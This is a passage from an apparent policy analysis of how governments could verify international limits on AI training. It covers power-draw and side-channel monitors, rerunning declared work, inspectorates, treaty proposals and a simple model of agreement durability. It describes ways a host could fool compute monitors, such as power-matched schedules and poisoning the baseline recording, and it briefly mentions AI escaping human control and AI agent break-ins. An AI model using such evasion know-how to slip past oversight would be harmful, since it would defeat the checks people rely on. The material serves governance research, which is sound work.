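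Sampling also misses work that leaves no record. Someone could secretly train a model inside the building and carry it out when it was finished. Inspectors therefore have to watch the exits and account for how the chips' time is used.

A power meter shows how much energy AI chips use, but a host can vary the energy each operation needs. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured how much hidden work this allows on Nvidia A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* With the power reading alone, the worst-case limit on hidden work was 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity. The limit can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a less precise number format that runs faster. A schedule designed to draw the same energy as honest work could hide at least 41 percent.

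When the inspector could also rerun the declared work under observed conditions, and the host accepted the tightest restrictions in the study, the limit on hidden work fell to 5.9 percent. If that figure carried over to the example, the host could hide the work of 590 chips, or about 425,000 chip-hours a month. A prohibited run needing 5 million chip-hours would then take about a year to complete in secret, compared with three weeks if the host used the whole data centre openly.

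### What sensors have detected so far

Inspectors would rather detect a training run while it is happening. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe to one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second samples of training, inference and ordinary computing. Their software identified the type of work with 97 percent accuracy, including on models that were new to it. Training was recognizable partly by the moment when the chip updates the model.

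*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested four ways of disguising training as inference. One disguise cut detection to between 48 and 88 percent, but an additional test for the disguised training updates brought it back to at least 98 percent. The paper also reports that a classifier using the chip's own readings caught only 43 percent of training under a similar disguise. That classifier, from *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), adds no overhead. For comparison, that paper cites a method based on detailed chip counters that adds 1,200 to 5,300 percent.

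Kimpson instead taught the software only what permitted work looks like, so that it would flag everything else. On one H200, it flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows containing prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. In continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds.

The monitor's weak point is the recording of permitted work, which inspectors have to make on the host's own chip. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, detection of the best-hidden run fell to zero. The monitor still caught undisguised training and raised no false alarms, so a simple test would not have exposed the problem. Inspectors would have to witness the recording and test the monitor with disguised training of their own.

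The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip. At that rate, 10,000 chips with a separate sensor on each would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Most of the 8.8 hours were idle time, so the rate might be higher on a busy chip. The experiment used a very small model, and nobody tuned the disguises to beat this detector, as a government probably would. The evidence for whole data centres is weaker, because *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, relies on simulated power readings.

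A smaller difficulty with rerunning work is that two chips can round numbers differently and give slightly different answers, even when the host is honest. *DiFR* (2025) offers a statistical test for whether a difference is harmless noise or a sign that the host used another model or other settings. When *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) tested the rerunning of training, the errors stayed small but grew as the checker repeated longer stretches. Shorter stretches keep the errors down but require the host to compute hashes more often, which slows training.

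### What each method needs

Scher and Thiergart assume that governments want an agreement and that some will spend billions of dollars trying to cheat. They think verification should make a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long. Their main methods differ a good deal in how soon anyone could use them:

| Method | What it checks | What it needs | Their estimate in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
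| Site visits, cameras and a chip register | Location | Existing hardware and human inspectors | Possible almost at once |
| Chips that report their own location | Location | New chips with better security | At least two years |
| A secure processor and tamper-proof case added to each chip | Location and use | New hardware fitted to existing chips | One to two years to develop, another to produce and fit |
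| Slow connections between groups of chips | Use | Slightly modified existing equipment, and inspectors | Probably feasible with minor changes |
| Rerunning a sample of the work | Use | Existing chips, in a data centre both sides trust | Work must start early |
| Testing models in a protected part of the chip | Abilities | Existing chips, which may not withstand a state | Basic versions soon |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Almost anything | People | Established practice in other fields |

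Slow connections between groups of chips could limit AI training without requiring inspectors to see any code. Chips in a group of 128 could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the rest of the building. The slow connections could still carry text to customers, but a large training run has to move far more data between groups. Better methods of training over slow connections would weaken the restriction.

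Physical access can often replace missing technology, so a government willing to admit inspectors could start verifying limits on AI without new chips. It could not verify every limit from the start, because tests of what models can do are still unreliable. MIRI's *Summary* of the report, published in March 2026, says AI capabilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

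The time estimates also assume that somebody does the work. Scher and Thiergart thought one version of FlexHEG, the secure add-on processor, could be ready for retrofitting after less than two years of design and testing. Seventeen months later, in April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described FlexHEG as in an early design stage.

### The Oxford study of July 2025

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025), a study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines which agreements could be verified even under bad conditions. Its four pessimistic assumptions are that developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that better algorithms may rapidly increase what a given amount of computing can do, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may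 have to cover that work.

| Kind of agreement | Example | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources | A joint international project | Yes | Yes |
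| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting and responding to an AI emergency | No | Maybe |
| Regulate data centres | Rules on training and use | No | Yes |
| Regulate weapons | Rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The study finds that governments could verify many agreements without speculative technology, though some would require major investment in new equipment. It also finds that technical and political barriers may prevent agreement on detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons, and that research and policy changes now could make later agreements cheaper and less risky for national security.

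Harack and his co-authors think engineers could design, build and install devices outside the AI chip in as little as several months of focused effort. New features inside the chip would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI computing. A scheme for data centres would also need a neutral facility that both sides had checked, like the sealed room in the example. They consider such a scheme feasible within a few years, but say the difficulty, cost and time of recording network traffic at scale are largely unknown.

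The study's most important claim, the change from "no" to "yes" for data centres, is a judgement rather than a measurement. Other reports reach similar conclusions, but the field is small. Scher also co-wrote the Oxford study, and Miles Brundage of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute worked on both that study and the report by Baker and colleagues. Their agreement is therefore less reassuring than it would be if the teams had no members in common.

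### Tests and plans in 2026

*AI Verification* (Harack 2026) describes the most developed demonstration with a government partner. The nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected one another's code, then ran it on data they kept secret from each other. They used confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that protects data even while the chip is processing it. Harack thinks companies and regulators could use the method at scale now, but he would not rely on it against a determined attack by the United States or China.

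Other teams are trying to combine separate techniques into a complete system. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that the engineering firm Amodo is building to record network traffic and rerun work on a rack of H200 chips, but it gives no results yet. Cankaya and colleagues have only a design for their traffic recorder. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts.

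Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project that the start-up is setting up at a government-funded research institute. Lucid will fit equipment to two servers with 16 Nvidia H100 chips in total. The equipment is meant to confirm, while the servers do real work, where the chips are, how the host uses them and which model they are running. The institute's security experts will try to defeat the equipment, using a test plan that Lucid does not see in advance, and both sides have agreed to publish failures as well as successes.

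That independence makes Lucid's project more convincing than a company testing its own product. Its targets are modest, however. Lucid hopes to estimate computing from power use to within 10 percent, and in the example, a 10 percent error could by itself hide the work of 1,000 chips. Lucid also says that nobody has worked out how to scale up from two servers to 100,000 chips, and that its system cannot detect undeclared chips. A separate site in Sunnyvale, California, offers researchers free access if they commit to publishing what they find, but Lucid Computing's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* does not guarantee them any AI chips.

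In its own progress report, which Lucid cites, Amodo rates several essential parts as not on track, including the security of the computers that rerun work, the installation of network taps, and physical security. Attempts to break the rerunning method have not started. The Oxford study's five years of serious effort began only recently, if they have begun at all.

Nobody has measured the cost of a complete system either. Cankaya aims for the equipment to add less than 10 percent, and ideally less than 1 percent, to the price of the hardware it monitors. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, the chips in the example would cost $300 million, so the inspection equipment would have to cost under $30 million, and ideally under $3 million. These figures exclude the inspectors' wages.

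### Why Brundage wants research on credible signals

Brundage's 2024 paper *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* argues for this kind of work on broader grounds. It calls an AI developer benign if it poses no significant danger to third parties. To judge a developer benign, outsiders would need high confidence that it will not cause a catastrophe by accident or let thieves cause one, that its statements about risks and uses are complete and accurate, and that it does not plan to harm anyone. They would also need to see signs of any change in its plans early enough to act.

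He expects developers and armies that cannot show this to cut corners on safety, because each fears that others will take advantage of its caution. Better evidence would ease that pressure, which would help cautious developers but would not restrain those that are racing.

Brundage proposes five kinds of work. Researchers would establish what information can prove that AI work is benign without revealing too much. Governments would track computing well enough to rule out large secret projects, since a country can hardly prove its intentions by showing inspectors one clean data centre if it might have another in secret. They would also combine intelligence, inspections and domestic rules with an international scheme that pays whistleblowers for exposing false claims. He also wants more research to support this work, and prominent trials modelled on the American and Soviet measurements of each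 other's nuclear tests in 1988.

He concedes that a military that could prove its AI harmless might decide not to, because it wants to frighten an opponent or keep its options open. Trials could still help distinguish these cases from ones where a government wants to offer proof but lacks the means.

### How inspection can be a signal and reveal others

Paying for verification can be a costly signal, depending on what the money buys. A company racing to develop AI might gladly fund research on inspecting data centres, since it would get good publicity and perhaps a way to watch its rivals. Fitting working monitors to its own chips before anyone else has agreed to do so is more informative, because a company with something to hide would also risk exposure, as it would with embedded evaluators.

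If inspection became good enough to make secret racing impossible, accepting it would reveal less about a company's motives, since even a company inclined to race would rather both companies hold back than both race. Its rival would also have less need to know those motives, because inspectors would be limiting what the company could do.

Inspection also lets outsiders check other signals. Anthropic said it had put off pretraining its next model until January 2027, but outsiders could not tell whether the run had started. A monitor like Kimpson's could help, because it checks whether chips are doing the work their owner declared. Anthropic could have declared the work that would continue and let an outsider investigate anything else. This would be easiest on chips that only serve customers. Research clusters would be harder because they run many kinds of job, and an inspector would need a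 trustworthy recording of each kind.

### Hidden chips, better algorithms and stolen secrets

A government could sign an agreement, open its known data centres and train its model at a secret one. Scher and Thiergart think this is easier to prevent by tracking chips from the factory than by searching for buildings. They suggest that searches might find a site with more than 50,000 AI chips, but that several groups of about 5,000 could carry out a large training run together. Tracking new chips would not cover the millions already in use, and nobody has a central record of those. Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would have to find some of them, so an agreement signed soon would start with some chips unaccounted for.

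Better algorithms weaken any limit on computing. Suppose the computing needed for an ability halves every year. A limit of $10^{26}$ operations would have to fall to about $3 \times 10^{24}$ within five years to keep that ability out of reach. Gaps in inspection would also matter more. In the example, 590 chips' worth of work might go undetected, and after three years that much work could do what takes 4,720 chips today. An agreement would need a quick way to lower its limits, which negotiators may find harder to accept than the original limit.

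*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the difference between training and inference may stop being a useful boundary as models gain more ability from the computing they use to answer. A host could then keep its promise not to train and still make its AI more dangerous. Rerunning the host's computations would help more than classifying them by power use, because it shows which model the host ran and for what purpose.

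Companies and governments also fear that inspectors would steal their secrets. The procedure in the example reduces this risk because confidential data never leaves the host's site, even in encrypted form. But a spy could bribe an inspector or tamper with the equipment, and a sealed room full of valuable data would be an obvious target. Cankaya wants inspection teams drawn from different backgrounds to watch one another. That may be enough for commercial models, but a military laboratory might reasonably refuse inspection, and exempting it would give a government somewhere to hide a training run.

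Monitoring equipment supplied by one side could contain a backdoor. Nobody can fully check a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so China and the United States would each have reason to distrust a monitor made by the other. The design by Cankaya and colleagues does not need a chip that both sides trust. A passive glass splitter sends the host a copy of everything that goes to the inspector, and the host can recompute the hashes to check that nothing else is leaving. The design is good in theory, but nobody has built it yet.

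Tools that can switch chips off are more worrying than tools that only observe them. If one government held the controls, it could shut down its rival's data centres in a crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. Most limits would not need a remote switch, and leaving it out would probably make inspection much easier to accept.

### An inspectorate and its staff

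Somebody has to install the equipment, guard it and decide what an alarm means. Filling one guard post around the clock takes about five people, so if each side kept two guards on duty at a site, the two sides together would need about 20 people there. A hundred sites would need about 2,000 guards, not counting engineers. Moving training to small data centres, which the Oxford study assumes is possible, would therefore be expensive as well as technically awkward.

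The two sides would also need rules for handling failed checks, which might come from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray flipping a bit in a chip's memory. The agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every fault as a violation, but accepting every excuse would let a cheat blame the equipment. Cankaya wants tests beforehand to establish which false alarms are normal, then agreed stages of disclosure that end in a finding of error or malice. The two sides should also agree on who can demand the next stage, since the nuclear experts of 1958 left open the question of a veto over inspections.

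Earlier verification systems have taken from months to decades to build. American and Soviet inspectors began work in July 1988, seven months after their governments signed the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957, three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed it. The organisation that inspects chemical plants opened in 1997, more than four years after countries began signing the Chemical Weapons Convention. The nuclear test ban's monitoring network is still unfinished after 30 years.

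The missile inspectors could start quickly because they mostly counted and measured large objects, and both armies already had people who knew the weapons. Counting AI chips in declared data centres might begin almost as quickly. Checking what the chips compute would take longer, because very few people have calibrated a sensor on a working AI cluster while its operator tried to deceive them. Lucid's testbed could train some of the inspectors needed for this work.

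## Tools first or commitments first: the competing proposals

Most tools for checking compliance with limits on AI are unfinished, and people who want to slow AI development disagree about whether to wait for them. Some would build tools and diplomatic channels before asking any government for a promise. Others think governments could pause development, send in inspectors or start on a treaty now. Researchers at Chatham House, a British policy institute, expect no binding commitments until a crisis forces governments to act.

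A promise that nobody can check may collapse and make later talks harder, as the nuclear testing moratorium of 1958–61 did. But a government that doesn't want limits can also delay them for years by saying the verification tools aren't ready.

### Building tools before asking for limits

The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked Washington to support work on tools but did not ask for a slowdown. Mowshowitz defends putting tools first in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He argues that the world may need to pace AI, and that if the groundwork hasn't been laid by then, it will be too late to coordinate or governments will have to do so by much worse means.

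A government can pay for inspection research without deciding whether it would ever accept a limit, so few people have reason to oppose the funding. The seismologists in Geneva worked on those terms for 17 years. Good tools also make a later agreement easier to accept, because a country that can admit inspectors without exposing its secrets gives up less by signing.

The drawback is that a government set on racing can fund the same research and answer every call for restraint by saying the tools aren't ready. It would lose that excuse if it announced beforehand what the tools had to achieve, for example that inspectors must catch 95 percent of prohibited training runs within a month. Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have set such a standard.

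### Putting inspectors inside the labs

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments need no new technology. Under its proposal for whole-lab inspection, the United States and China would each have inspectors working inside the other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could walk around the sites, question staff, and read internal messages, code and records of computing use, but could not change anything.

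AI companies already log their experiments, and most record employees' screens and keystrokes, so giving inspectors access might be fairly simple. Inspectors could look first at the jobs using the most computing power and ask whether they were meant to improve AI. They could also limit how long AI agents work unsupervised, or allow further training only for approved purposes such as medicine. To find hidden projects, they would compare chip makers' sales records with the chips that companies declared, then check satellite images and electricity use.

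The obvious difficulty with checks is that they could expose trade secrets. The Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026) says that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. AI Frontiers replies that states can steal most of this anyway, by hacking companies or bribing staff.

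That reply understates the change. Theft takes time, usually gets only part of what the thief wants, and becomes harder as companies improve their security, whereas an inspector with a login could read everything on the first day. The article compares its plan to the inspections in which Americans and Russians counted each other's warheads. Unlike counting warheads, though, reading an AI lab's code might teach inspectors how to build a better version of what they are inspecting.

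Political will is therefore not the only thing missing. Governments are less willing to accept inspection when it exposes their secrets, and better tools would reduce that exposure. An American offer of whole-lab inspection would still be a strong signal, because it would give away the lead that a United States seeking dominance would want to keep. China's acceptance would be a weaker signal, because China is behind and has more to learn.

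AI Frontiers suggests slowing the AI development of whichever side refuses, through export controls, sabotage of chip suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs. These may be among the worse means that Mowshowitz has in mind. A host that expected such measures would also worry about what an inspector might learn.

### Pausing first to show that America is serious

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for a bleak 2025 forecast about AI, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). To get there, its researcher Eli Lifland proposes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the United States first pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to "signal seriousness to China", and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American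 companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will require slowing down for many years, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably unavoidable. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he believes AI can be built safely.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say in *How to pace the US frontier* that Washington could require a pause without new tools and with essentially no further preparation, although preparation would make it cheaper and more effective. For example, a temporary rule could make companies use all their computing power to serve customers. A later rule might reserve 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research whose code and results companies would have to publish, leaving 5 percent for everything else. A more ambitious version would let outside assessors enforce a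 maximum risk, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. A company that stayed at that limit for a year would run a total risk of about 11 percent, so the assessors would need much better methods than they have now.

A national pause would be a far larger sacrifice than anything Anthropic has made. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Waiting 14 days before using each new AI model for research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and waiting 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. These estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that a rival should not judge a pause by its length alone.

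A Chinese government that wanted to race could exploit an American pause by agreeing to talks and raising enough technical questions to drag them out. MIRI's researchers estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. Lifland and colleagues point out that China would also slow down, because it would have weaker American models to copy or steal. That could give Washington more than six months, but it would still have to distinguish stalling from honest disagreement before its lead ran out.

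A pause could also make restarting development more dangerous. The essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* argues that sudden jumps in capability are the main source of catastrophic risk, and that a pause does harm if it makes them more likely. This could happen if chips and research ideas piled up during the pause and companies then used them all at once. Limiting how fast companies could resume would reduce the danger, but the limit would have to stay in force after the pause ended.

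### A treaty that arrives in phases

MIRI has drafted a treaty to prevent superintelligence until people can build it safely, which might take decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) describes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs of more than $10^{24}$ operations. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ operations would need the coalition's approval, and it would monitor them. The ban would rule out training another model on the scale of China's DeepSeek-R1, which took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations.

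Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored building. If each chip performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and five years to reach the upper one. A small hidden group could therefore easily evade the approval rule but would need years to break the ban. Better algorithms would let the same group build a more capable model without crossing either threshold, so the draft also restricts research on such algorithms.

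The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes that countries take on these duties in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building, then developing verification and gradually adding commitments. Countries that stayed out would lose access to advanced chips. Any country moving towards superintelligence, whether or not it had signed, would face sanctions, then cyberattacks, and finally the seizure or disabling of its hardware.

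Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would mean giving up the American lead, forgoing useful AI, risking leaks of sensitive information and creating some openings for authoritarian control. They accept these drawbacks because they think racing to superintelligence could end in human extinction. They also say that the political will for the treaty does not exist yet.

Enforcement is the draft's biggest weakness. The coalition could put great pressure on a small country that makes no chips, but it would have no comparable leverage over the United States or China, and each would be dangerous to attack. Phasing doesn't solve this, because either government could complete the easy phases, learn a good deal about its rival's chips, and leave before the ban took effect.

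### A treaty with a trigger

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, would set a size above which they had to examine a model during its development. Training could continue unless they found an unacceptable risk, in which case the governments that had signed would have to make sure the developer paused. The treaty would ideally cover military models too.

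A government gives up less on the day it signs this treaty than it would by signing a ban. That makes the treaty easier to agree on, but also easier to sign insincerely, because a government can hope the trigger never occurs.

The institutes would also struggle to decide when to pull it. Britain's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Security rules may also prevent an institute from closely examining models made abroad. China and the United States would then each have to rely on the other's institute to stop the other's companies. Even supporters of such treaties disagree about which models to cover. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds ranging from $10^{21}$ to $10^{25}$ operations, a factor of 10,000.

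Governments could already lay some of the groundwork without a treaty by requiring security audits of AI developers, identity checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing power, and reports of harm caused by AI.

### Preparing for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues consider binding coordination on many aspects of AI "close to impossible" for now. They argue that the US government has no incentive to accept international limits when it can regulate its own companies, and that governments know far less about the technology than the companies do. A crisis could briefly make coordination more feasible, so they recommend preparing treaty texts that governments could adopt quickly, giving AI safety institutes emergency powers, and developing ways to shut down or repair models fast. They also recommend diplomatic back-channels and contacts between experts, so that officials know whom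 to call.

The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* also doubts that rivals would accept a pause they could not verify. It favours restraints that benefit a country whatever its rival does, such as requiring a person to authorise lethal force and keeping a crisis line open. These restraints are sensible, but a government racing to build the best AI would have the same reasons to adopt them. Adopting them would therefore not slow the race or reveal much about which governments wanted to slow it.

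The Chatham House approach depends on a crisis severe enough to make governments act but mild enough that they still can. If an AI system permanently escaped human control, it would be too late. The paper does not present crises as desirable, and its forecast has held up so far. After the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026, the United States and China agreed to talk and American companies signed a voluntary accord, but nobody accepted a binding limit.

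### A staged charter for companies

Another plan assumes that a president who suddenly became alarmed about superintelligence would have to act within weeks. Its model is the Cuban missile crisis, when Kennedy and about 15 advisers made the main decisions in 13 days.

In the first two to four weeks, the president would hurry to settle on a strategy and seek a first deal. An interim deal would then gain about three months. Leading American companies would sign a voluntary Pacing Charter that set out what they would not do and how they would check one another. The government would tighten control of the largest data centres and include China, relying on spies, satellites and inspectors. A durable agreement would follow, with better verification and perhaps a role for Congress. Superintelligence would come last, if people wanted it and knew how to build it safely.

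The companies would stop before AI began improving itself without constraint, rather than immediately. That point may be hard to recognise. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei writes that recursive self-improvement is "a broad spectrum of activities" and that some of it has been going on for years. A charter would have to name an observable limit, such as the age or capability of the models that companies may use for research.

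The plan also calls for preparing inspection procedures, chip records and satellite monitoring first, because the government would need them in the first weeks of an interim deal. Elaborate secure hardware could wait until after the deal, when far more money and experts would be available. This is a useful way to set priorities, but even the simpler monitoring devices may take more than three months to build and install, so the interim deal might expire before its replacement was ready.

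### A model of openings and durability

A simple model helps to show where these proposals disagree. The chance of a lasting agreement is the chance of a political opening multiplied by the chance that an agreement reached in that opening holds:

$$P(\text{lasting}) = P(\text{opening}) \times P(\text{holds}).$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that demanding commitments gives a 40% chance of an opening, but that an agreement without tools holds only 20% of the time. The chance of a lasting agreement is then 8%. Asking only for tools creates less pressure, so the chance of an opening is 25%, but an agreement then holds half the time, so the chance of a lasting agreement is 12.5%. Doing both raises that chance to 20% (40% times 50%), if neither effort weakens the other.

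Demanding commitments without tools is also the most likely to produce an agreement that later collapses, with a probability of 0.32 compared with 0.125 for tools alone. This matters if a collapse discourages the next attempt.

Other assumptions change the ranking:

| Assumption | Commitments only | Tools only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.08 | 0.125 | 0.20 |
| Simple inspection already makes agreements hold 0.45 of the time | 0.18 | 0.125 | 0.20 |
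| Demands harden opposition, cutting the chance of an opening to 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.125 | 0.10 |
| Work on tools becomes an excuse, cutting openings to 0.15 alone and 0.3 with demands | 0.08 | 0.075 | 0.15 |
| Seven in ten openings come before the tools are ready | 0.08 | 0.073 | 0.116 |
| Only a crisis creates an opening, with a chance of 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

New tools add very little and demands matter most if AI Frontiers is right about inspection. If Chatham House is right about crises, demands add nothing and preparation matters most. Doing both ranks first or ties for first in every row except the one where demands cause a backlash. It can also rank lower if each effort slightly weakens the other. For example, if the chance of an opening fell from 0.4 to 0.3 and the chance of holding fell from 0.5 to 0.4, doing both would give 0.12, just below tools alone.

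A pause could help by giving engineers time to finish. If it reduced the share of openings that came too early from seven in ten to three in ten, the result for doing both would rise from 0.116 to 0.164. A pause would have this effect only if dangerous AI arrived later everywhere, which a pause in one country cannot guarantee.

The model's main weakness is that it treats the two chances as independent. A government is more likely to negotiate if it expects an agreement to last, so working tools could help start negotiations as well as make agreements last.

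### Do early demands help or hurt?

Amodei's call for pacing in September 2026 was a recent test of making demands early. President Trump rejected it, and Alberto reports that China called it a "Cold War playbook". China had a specific reason to object, because the plan also included strict limits on chip exports, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. Its reaction therefore may not show that early demands by themselves harden opposition, and Beijing might respond differently to a demand that did not come with a plan to keep it behind.

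Thirteen days after the essay appeared, Washington announced its AI dialogue with Beijing, which shows that neither Amodei's demand nor the hostile replies made talks impossible. Diplomats may have been planning the dialogue already, so Amodei can't take credit for it. One episode is too little to show whether demands make talks more or less likely.

The evidence that preparation becomes an excuse for not committing is also mixed. In 1985 the Reagan administration cited poor verification as a reason to keep testing nuclear weapons, but it would probably have kept testing anyway. Preparation matters more when a government already wants an agreement, or comes to want one suddenly.

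### What disasters have led to

Past disasters offer better evidence on this last point:

| Disaster or warning | What was already in place | International result |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, 1979 | The International Atomic Energy Agency | No treaty |
| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | A UN framework and substitutes for the harmful chemicals | The Montreal Protocol in 1987 |
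| Chernobyl nuclear accident, 1986 | The International Atomic Energy Agency, with the Soviet Union as a member | Two binding conventions within five months |
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 | The Financial Stability Board and stricter bank rules |
| WannaCry cyberattack, 2017 | National cyber agencies, but no international body in charge | Clearer norms, and reforms mostly at home |
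| COVID-19 | The World Health Organization | A treaty in 2025, without the United States or direct enforcement |

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that crises lead to better governance when officials can use existing institutions, experts and monitoring. WannaCry fits this conclusion well. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, but no international body had the authority to respond.

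But existing institutions are not enough. The same atomic agency existed after both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Very little radiation escaped from the American plant, whereas Chernobyl's fallout spread across Europe and made the accident an international problem. COVID-19 harmed almost every country, but governments argued about its origin and competed for vaccines, and the pandemic treaty took more than three years to negotiate.

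People tend to study famous disasters, so we can't use the table to estimate how often disasters lead to agreements. It does show what kind of agreement comes quickly. The Chernobyl conventions required countries to report accidents and help one another, but did not limit anyone's reactors. The Montreal Protocol limited chemicals that manufacturers could replace at a profit. None of these agreements required a country to give up the lead in a technology it considered vital to its security.

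An AI disaster could make it much easier for governments to agree on incident reporting and emergency help, but not on a cap on training. Investigators might also take months to establish whether a model, its developer or a user was responsible, while political support for an agreement faded. Governments could prepare by agreeing now on what records companies must keep and who may examine them.

### When there is no time for a sequence

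The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that delay makes its proposed treaty harder to enforce, because better chips and algorithms let smaller projects do more. The Oxford study estimated that developing the ability to verify rules for data centres might take five years of serious effort. If dangerous systems arrive in two years, a plan that finishes the tools before starting negotiations would be too late. In the model, asking only for tools is worse than demanding commitments without them if more than 60 percent of openings come before the tools are ready.

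Governments could avoid choosing between tools and commitments by agreeing at each stage only to what inspectors can already check. They could agree now to count chips and admit visitors to declared data centres, then add limits on training once the monitoring equipment passes a published test. A government that refused to count chips could not use unfinished technology as an excuse.

This would risk repeating the 1963 test ban bargain, which left underground tests for later. A fixed date for negotiating the harder limits would help. So would a temporary cap that stayed in force until the talks finished, because it would give a country that wanted to keep racing a reason to finish them.
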